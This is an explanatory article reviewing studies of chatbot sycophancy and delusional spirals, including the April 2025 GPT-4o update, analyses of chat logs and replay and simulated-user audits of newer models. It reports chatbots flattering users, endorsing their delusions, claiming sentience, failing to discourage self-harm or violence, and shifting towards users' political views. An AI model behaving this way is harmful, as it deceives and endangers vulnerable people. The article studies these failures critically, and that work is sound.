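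Something this rare is also hard to detect. If a detection system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, false alarms alone would come to about 0.05% of users. It could also miss people like Brooks, whose conversation was full of mathematics. ChatGPT recognized that he was in distress only after the delusion had ended and he told it so.

### The April 2025 update

A sudden change in how sycophantic a chatbot is could provide better evidence than either kind of count. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, after which the model flattered users so much that many complained. OpenAI said that the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. One suspected cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

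Everyone on the updated version got a more sycophantic chatbot for a few days, whether or not they were vulnerable. If sycophancy causes delusional spirals, they should have begun more often during those days than in the weeks before and after. People would not have had time to become more prone to psychosis, so a sharp rise followed by a fall would be hard to explain otherwise.

The best-known cases don't fit such a simple pattern. Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the update. An article on the website of Edelson, the law firm representing his parents, also says OpenAI withdrew the update less than three weeks after his death. Brooks first asked about pi on 6 May, after OpenAI had restored the earlier version, and Torres raised the simulation theory the same month. So the update can't have contributed to Adam's death, and it can't explain what ChatGPT told Brooks from May onwards.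 Sycophancy could still be to blame, because the versions before and after the update were also sycophantic. Brooks's logs are full of flattery from the restored version, which was supposedly more balanced.

The known cases are also too few for the comparison. If two dozen had begun at random over a year, we would expect about 0.25 cases to begin in any four-day period, or 0.5 if the update had doubled the risk. With 1,000 cases a year, the expected numbers would be about 11 and 22, a difference large enough to detect. Researchers would also have to date each case by when the user's belief started to grow, because many cases surface months later, when a journalist or lawyer hears of them, and news coverage can increase the number of reports even if no more people are falling ill.

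Over a longer period, other changes make it harder to identify what caused a rise in cases. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed Brooks's transcript, pointed to a memory feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier chats, so a new conversation doesn't start entirely afresh. The New York Times reporters wrote that the feature was released in February 2025 and that reports of delusional chats seemed to rise at about the same time. The number of users was also growing quickly, which would increase the number of cases even if each user's risk stayed the same.

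OpenAI could run a much better test by applying the system behind its October estimates to ChatGPT conversations from April and May 2025. It could then compare the share of users who showed signs of psychosis or mania before, during and after the update. It would have to judge users' messages separately from the chatbot's, because wilder replies from the chatbot could be mistaken for a rise in illness. It would also have to follow people for several weeks, since Brooks's delusion lasted that long. OpenAI could also study the period around its removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but by then many users had already moved to newer models, and those still using GPT-4o were probably the most attached to it.

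## Chat logs from users who developed delusions

If chatbots only agree with beliefs that users bring, they should follow users' lead throughout a conversation. Researchers with complete logs can test this by counting how often each side endorses a delusion and checking whether each side's messages predict the other's. In the largest set of such logs, users had the stronger immediate effect on chatbots, but the chatbots endorsed delusions almost twice as often as the users did and kept returning to them.

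### Collecting and labelling the logs

Moore and colleagues collected some of their 19 logs through an online survey, run between September 2025 and January 2026, in which volunteers could describe their experience and upload their chats. The rest came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them emotionally. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common delusions are, even among people who report harm. They also had no official diagnoses.

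Two of the 19 users supplied almost half of the 391,562 messages. A percentage of all messages could therefore mostly reflect those two users, so the researchers usually report averages that weight each user equally.

The team, which included a psychiatrist, drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a chatbot's claim to be sentient. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fit each message, from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. A score of 7 or more usually counted as a match, but some codes, including those about harm, required at least a 9.

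To check these labels, team members judged 560 messages without seeing Gemini's answers. Gemini agreed with their majority verdict 77.9% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.566 between Gemini and the human majority and 0.613 among the humans, so people also found many of these messages hard to classify.

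Gemini's mistakes were mostly false matches. In the randomly drawn half of the sample, it found 49 matches and the humans found 25, so the rates that follow are more likely to be too high than too low.

### How often chatbots flattered users and claimed to be sentient

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages, averaged across users | Gemini's matches that human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
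| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

Moore and colleagues give the overall rate of sycophancy as more than 80% of chatbot messages in their introduction, but as more than 70% in the caption of their main graph. Their table of individual codes doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because one message can match several codes. The table shows only that the combined rate was at least 65%, the rate for affirmation alone.

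The figure for grand significance is the least reliable of the main results. Human raters rejected most of the 13 matches they checked, and they barely agreed about what counted (a kappa of 0.167). If they had confirmed the same proportion throughout the logs, the rate would be about 12% instead of 37.5%. Thirteen messages are too few for a good estimate, but the rejections suggest that the true rate could be much lower than 37.5%. The figure for claims of sentience is more reliable.

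The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence. Two researchers confirmed by hand that users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. The chatbot encouraged violence in a third of these cases according to the introduction and a caption, but in 17% according to another passage. The 17% may be a mistake, since the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases. The figure of a third is also doubtful, because human raters checked ten messages that Gemini had labelled as encouraging violence and agreed with the label for only three.

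In some of the counts, chatbots appear to follow users' lead. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do so within the next three messages. But users tend to express romantic interest in conversations that are already romantic, where the chatbot might have done so anyway. A fairer test would account for the earlier messages.

### Four paths of influence

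Mehta and colleagues built a statistical model to do this. It uses only one of the labels, whether a message endorsed a delusion, and predicts that label for each new message as follows:

1. Each speaker has a baseline chance of endorsing a delusion when no earlier message in the conversation has done so. For an average participant, this was about 7% for the chatbot and 5% for the user.
2. Each delusional message adds one to two running totals. One total tracks its influence on the other speaker, and the other tracks its influence on the same speaker's later messages. With two speakers, this makes four paths.
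3. Each time the speaker at the receiving end of a path writes a message, that path's total shrinks by a fixed proportion.
4. The model multiplies each total by the strength of its path and adds the result to the speaker's baseline log-odds.

In symbols, the running total on a path changes according to

*z*ₜ = e^(−λ) × (*z*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ),

where *u*ₜ is the number of new delusional messages on that path and λ is its rate of decay. If *β* is the strength of the path, its influence on the next message is *βz*ₜ. The half-life, ln 2/λ, is how many messages the receiving speaker writes before half the influence has gone.

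The table gives the estimates in log-odds. The strengths, half-lives and averages come from Mehta and colleagues. The two columns in between are calculated from the formula and show how much a single delusional message contributes.

| Path | Strength | Half-life in messages | Effect on the very next message | Total effect on all later messages | Average influence in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
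| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 4.0 | 1.09 |
| User to their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.0 | 0.39 |

Users influenced the chatbot's next message a little over twice as strongly as chatbots influenced the user's. The strengths of 5.68 and 1.25 differ by a factor of more than four, but the total shrinks once before it affects even the next message, and it shrinks faster on the path from user to chatbot. One delusional message from the user raised the chance of a delusional reply from a baseline of about 7% to 21%. One from the chatbot raised the chance that the user's next message would be delusional from a baseline of about 5% to 8%.

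Mehta and colleagues emphasize that the chatbot's influence on the user lasts longer. It exceeds the user's influence on the chatbot by the third message, but by then both have almost vanished. Over all later messages, a delusional message from the user still had more effect on the chatbot than one from the chatbot had on the user.

Chatbots nevertheless had a higher average influence on the other speaker (0.38) than users did (0.24), because they endorsed delusions much more often. Chatbots did so in 59,822 of their messages (28.6%), compared with 27,677 (15.3%) for users. The averages are too uncertain for us to be sure which is really larger.

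The chatbot's influence on its own later messages was, on average, nearly three times as large as any other influence measured. For about a quarter of chatbot messages, this influence multiplied the odds of a delusion by at least 7.39. Users' influence on their own later messages was that large for only 2.8% of their messages. This is plausible because a language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation, including its own earlier replies. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the initial push.

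### Does the chatbot's side matter at all?

Mehta and colleagues tested whether the chatbot only echoed users who would have become delusional anyway. They removed the path from chatbot to user and refitted the model, which then fit the data much worse. The test statistic was 2,988, whereas a value of around three would be typical if the path made no difference.

Such a large number shows that the improvement isn't a fluke, but the statistic grows with the amount of data, and with 180,921 user messages even a small improvement can produce a large number. Including the chatbot's influence raised the probability that the model gave to the correct label by about 0.8% on average. The chatbot's messages help to predict the user's, but only a little once the model knows what the user has already said.

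Taken at face value, the results suggest that users caused the sharp increases in delusional content, and chatbots sustained and extended them. The term "user-chosen direction" therefore fits the start of these conversations better than the whole.

Users did not always bring the idea that became a delusion. The model doesn't show who first voiced each delusion, and the baselines of 7% and 5% don't suggest that users were more likely than chatbots to begin one unprompted. The evidence that users usually brought the idea comes from summaries Moore and colleagues wrote after reading the logs, and some of the users they describe began with something ordinary. One wanted career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with the chatbot after it produced love letters.

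It can also be hard to tell whose idea a message expresses. One user asked for a text that would preserve the chatbot's personality. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into several other conversations, where the chatbot claimed that it had caused "emergent behavior". Any label on the pasted text would count towards the user's total, even though the chatbot wrote it.

### Other explanations for the pattern

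The chatbot's messages can predict the user's without the chatbot having influenced the user. The model includes a baseline for each user but not for each conversation, so it doesn't account for differences between one person's conversations, which might be about recipes one time and cosmic revelations another.

A chatbot's endorsement of a delusion can predict the user's next message without influencing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that neither side ever endorses a delusion in half of a user's conversations, and that in the other half every message from either side has a 40% chance of endorsing one, regardless of earlier messages. If the user's last message was ordinary, their next has a 15% chance of being delusional. That chance rises to 40% if the chatbot has just endorsed a delusion, because the endorsement shows that the conversation is in the second half.

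Mehta and colleagues include a longer record of the user's own messages, which would reveal much of the same information. But that record fades quickly in their model, so some of the apparent influence could still come from differences between conversations. This could inflate the estimates for all four paths, including the chatbot's influence on itself.

The labels could create a similar illusion. Gemini's input for each message included the three before it, so it might have labelled a user's "yes, go on" as delusional because it followed a delusional chatbot reply. Its instructions were to use earlier messages only to clarify meaning, but the meaning of "yes" depends entirely on them. Researchers could measure this effect by labelling the messages again with the other speaker's words hidden.

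The gap between 28.6% and 15.3% may partly reflect message length, since a longer message is more likely to contain a delusional sentence. In Allan Brooks's case, ChatGPT wrote more than ten words for every word he wrote. The labels also don't measure whether the chatbot made anyone more certain of their beliefs.

The estimates are also imprecise because they come from 19 people. The strength of the path from user to chatbot could plausibly be anywhere from 4.35 to 7.01. Like the crisis cases, these logs came to light because something had gone wrong. The model leaves out refusals and corrections, so we can't use it to learn how users respond when a chatbot disagrees.

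### Replaying the conversations with other chatbots

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by experimenting on the chatbot instead of the user. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 users. They gave other language models each conversation up to one of the user's messages and had GPT-5.1 judge the reply. Every test used the original transcript, so the user's words never depended on the new model's replies.

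The original chatbots produced delusional content in 86.2% of the replies in these excerpts. This category includes claims of sentience and mystical talk as well as endorsements of delusions. Every model tested had a lower rate, but the comparison overstates how much better they are. The researchers picked excerpts because the chatbot had behaved badly, so we should expect some improvement from regression to the mean alone. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate was only 50.3%.

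Results against that fairer benchmark are mixed. GPT-5.4 produced delusional content in 15.6% of its replies, a large improvement. It also discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant tests, compared with 25.0% for the original chatbots. But Gemini 2.5 Pro produced delusional content in 64.1% of its replies, and Grok 4.20 without reasoning did so in about 70%. Newer, larger or more deliberative models were not consistently better.

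In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues also varied how much of the earlier conversation a model could see. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, replies failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the usual excerpt and 41.1% with 350 more messages. The user's latest message was the same in both versions, so the earlier conversation must have caused the difference. This is better evidence than the chat logs that a long conversation can change a chatbot's behaviour, although it doesn't separate the effect of the user's earlier messages from that of the chatbot's.

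Delusional content also became more common as the conversation history grew, by about four percentage points for every 100 extra messages. This estimate adjusts for how often the chatbot had shown the same behaviour earlier, so the chatbot's tendency to repeat itself may not be the only reason for the increase.

### Do newer chatbots still follow the user?

Replayed conversations can't show how a user would react to a different reply, so other researchers have a second language model play the user. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had Kimi K2 act as someone drawn to conspiracy theories, grand ideas or pseudoscience. Over 20 rounds, research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT's website, copied ChatGPT's replies back to it, and graded those replies.

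GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, a total that includes flattery, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and bad advice. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply and was more likely to flatter the user than to push back. It was therefore less likely than GPT-4o to make a delusion worse, but not much more willing to disagree.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that results depended on how and when they tested a chatbot. GPT-4o behaved about twice as badly through the interface for programmers, which most audits use, as on the website. Through that interface, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones in August 2025, but by October helpful behaviours greatly outnumbered harmful ones. Test results may therefore not apply to the version people are using a few months later.

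Chatbots also go along with users' political views. *AI Pandering (2026)*, a preprint, tested ChatGPT and Grok on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, using simulated users who hinted at their politics without stating them. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and most strongly when that view was extreme. They also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. When chatbots aren't assigned a stance, as they are in persuasion experiments, they seem to drift towards what the user already thinks.

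### When the user is vulnerable

A chatbot might go along with a healthy user's opinions but become more careful with someone in distress. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 simulated users based on features of real cases. Each user became increasingly distressed over a 16-turn conversation and eventually expressed thoughts of self-harm or of hurting others. In one version the user was only distressed, and in the other the user also had a delusion, such as believing the AI was a god.

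Of the six models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and three smaller models, which anyone can download and run, did so in 53% to 61%.

The delusion also made some models less likely to help. They recognized distress about equally often in both versions, but were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the user to support when the distress was part of a delusion. One model treated self-harm as dangerous in an ordinary conversation but as meaningful when the user gave it a spiritual purpose. Telling models to assess the user's distress before replying didn't solve the problem. Telling them to look for delusions and giving them guidance on how to respond worked better, though they still gave less help than in ordinary conversations.

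GPT-5.5's rate of under 5% is much lower than the 15.6% for GPT-5.4 in *DelusionEval*, but we can't conclude that OpenAI fixed the problem between the two versions. The studies define delusional replies differently. GPT-5.5 also wrote all the chatbot's replies in its conversations, while GPT-5.4 took over from a chatbot that had often already endorsed the delusion. If chatbots tend to continue what earlier replies began, GPT-5.4 faced the harder test.

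Friendly chatbots may be more likely to agree with vulnerable users. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* describes how Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer. The warmer versions were about 40% more likely than the originals to agree with users' false beliefs. They also made more factual errors, and the gap was widest when users expressed feelings such as sadness. Models retrained to sound colder were as accurate as the originals, so retraining alone doesn't explain the errors.

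These audits measure the chatbot's replies, whereas *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) measured the language of simulated users based on people's Reddit posts. Some of these people had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations or feeling detached from reality, while others had never posted about mental health. Over 34 turns with a chatbot, language resembling the posts in those forums increased among simulated users based on the first group, but stayed level or declined among the rest.

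The increase alone doesn't show that the chatbot was responsible, because the simulated user was a language model imitating five of a person's posts and might have drifted further into the role with any partner. But when Shimgekar and colleagues changed the chatbot's behaviour by telling it how strongly the user's latest language resembled those posts, the increase was much smaller. The chatbot's replies therefore affected the course of the simulated conversation. A similar experiment with real people would be unethical, and we don't know whether they would respond as the simulated user did.
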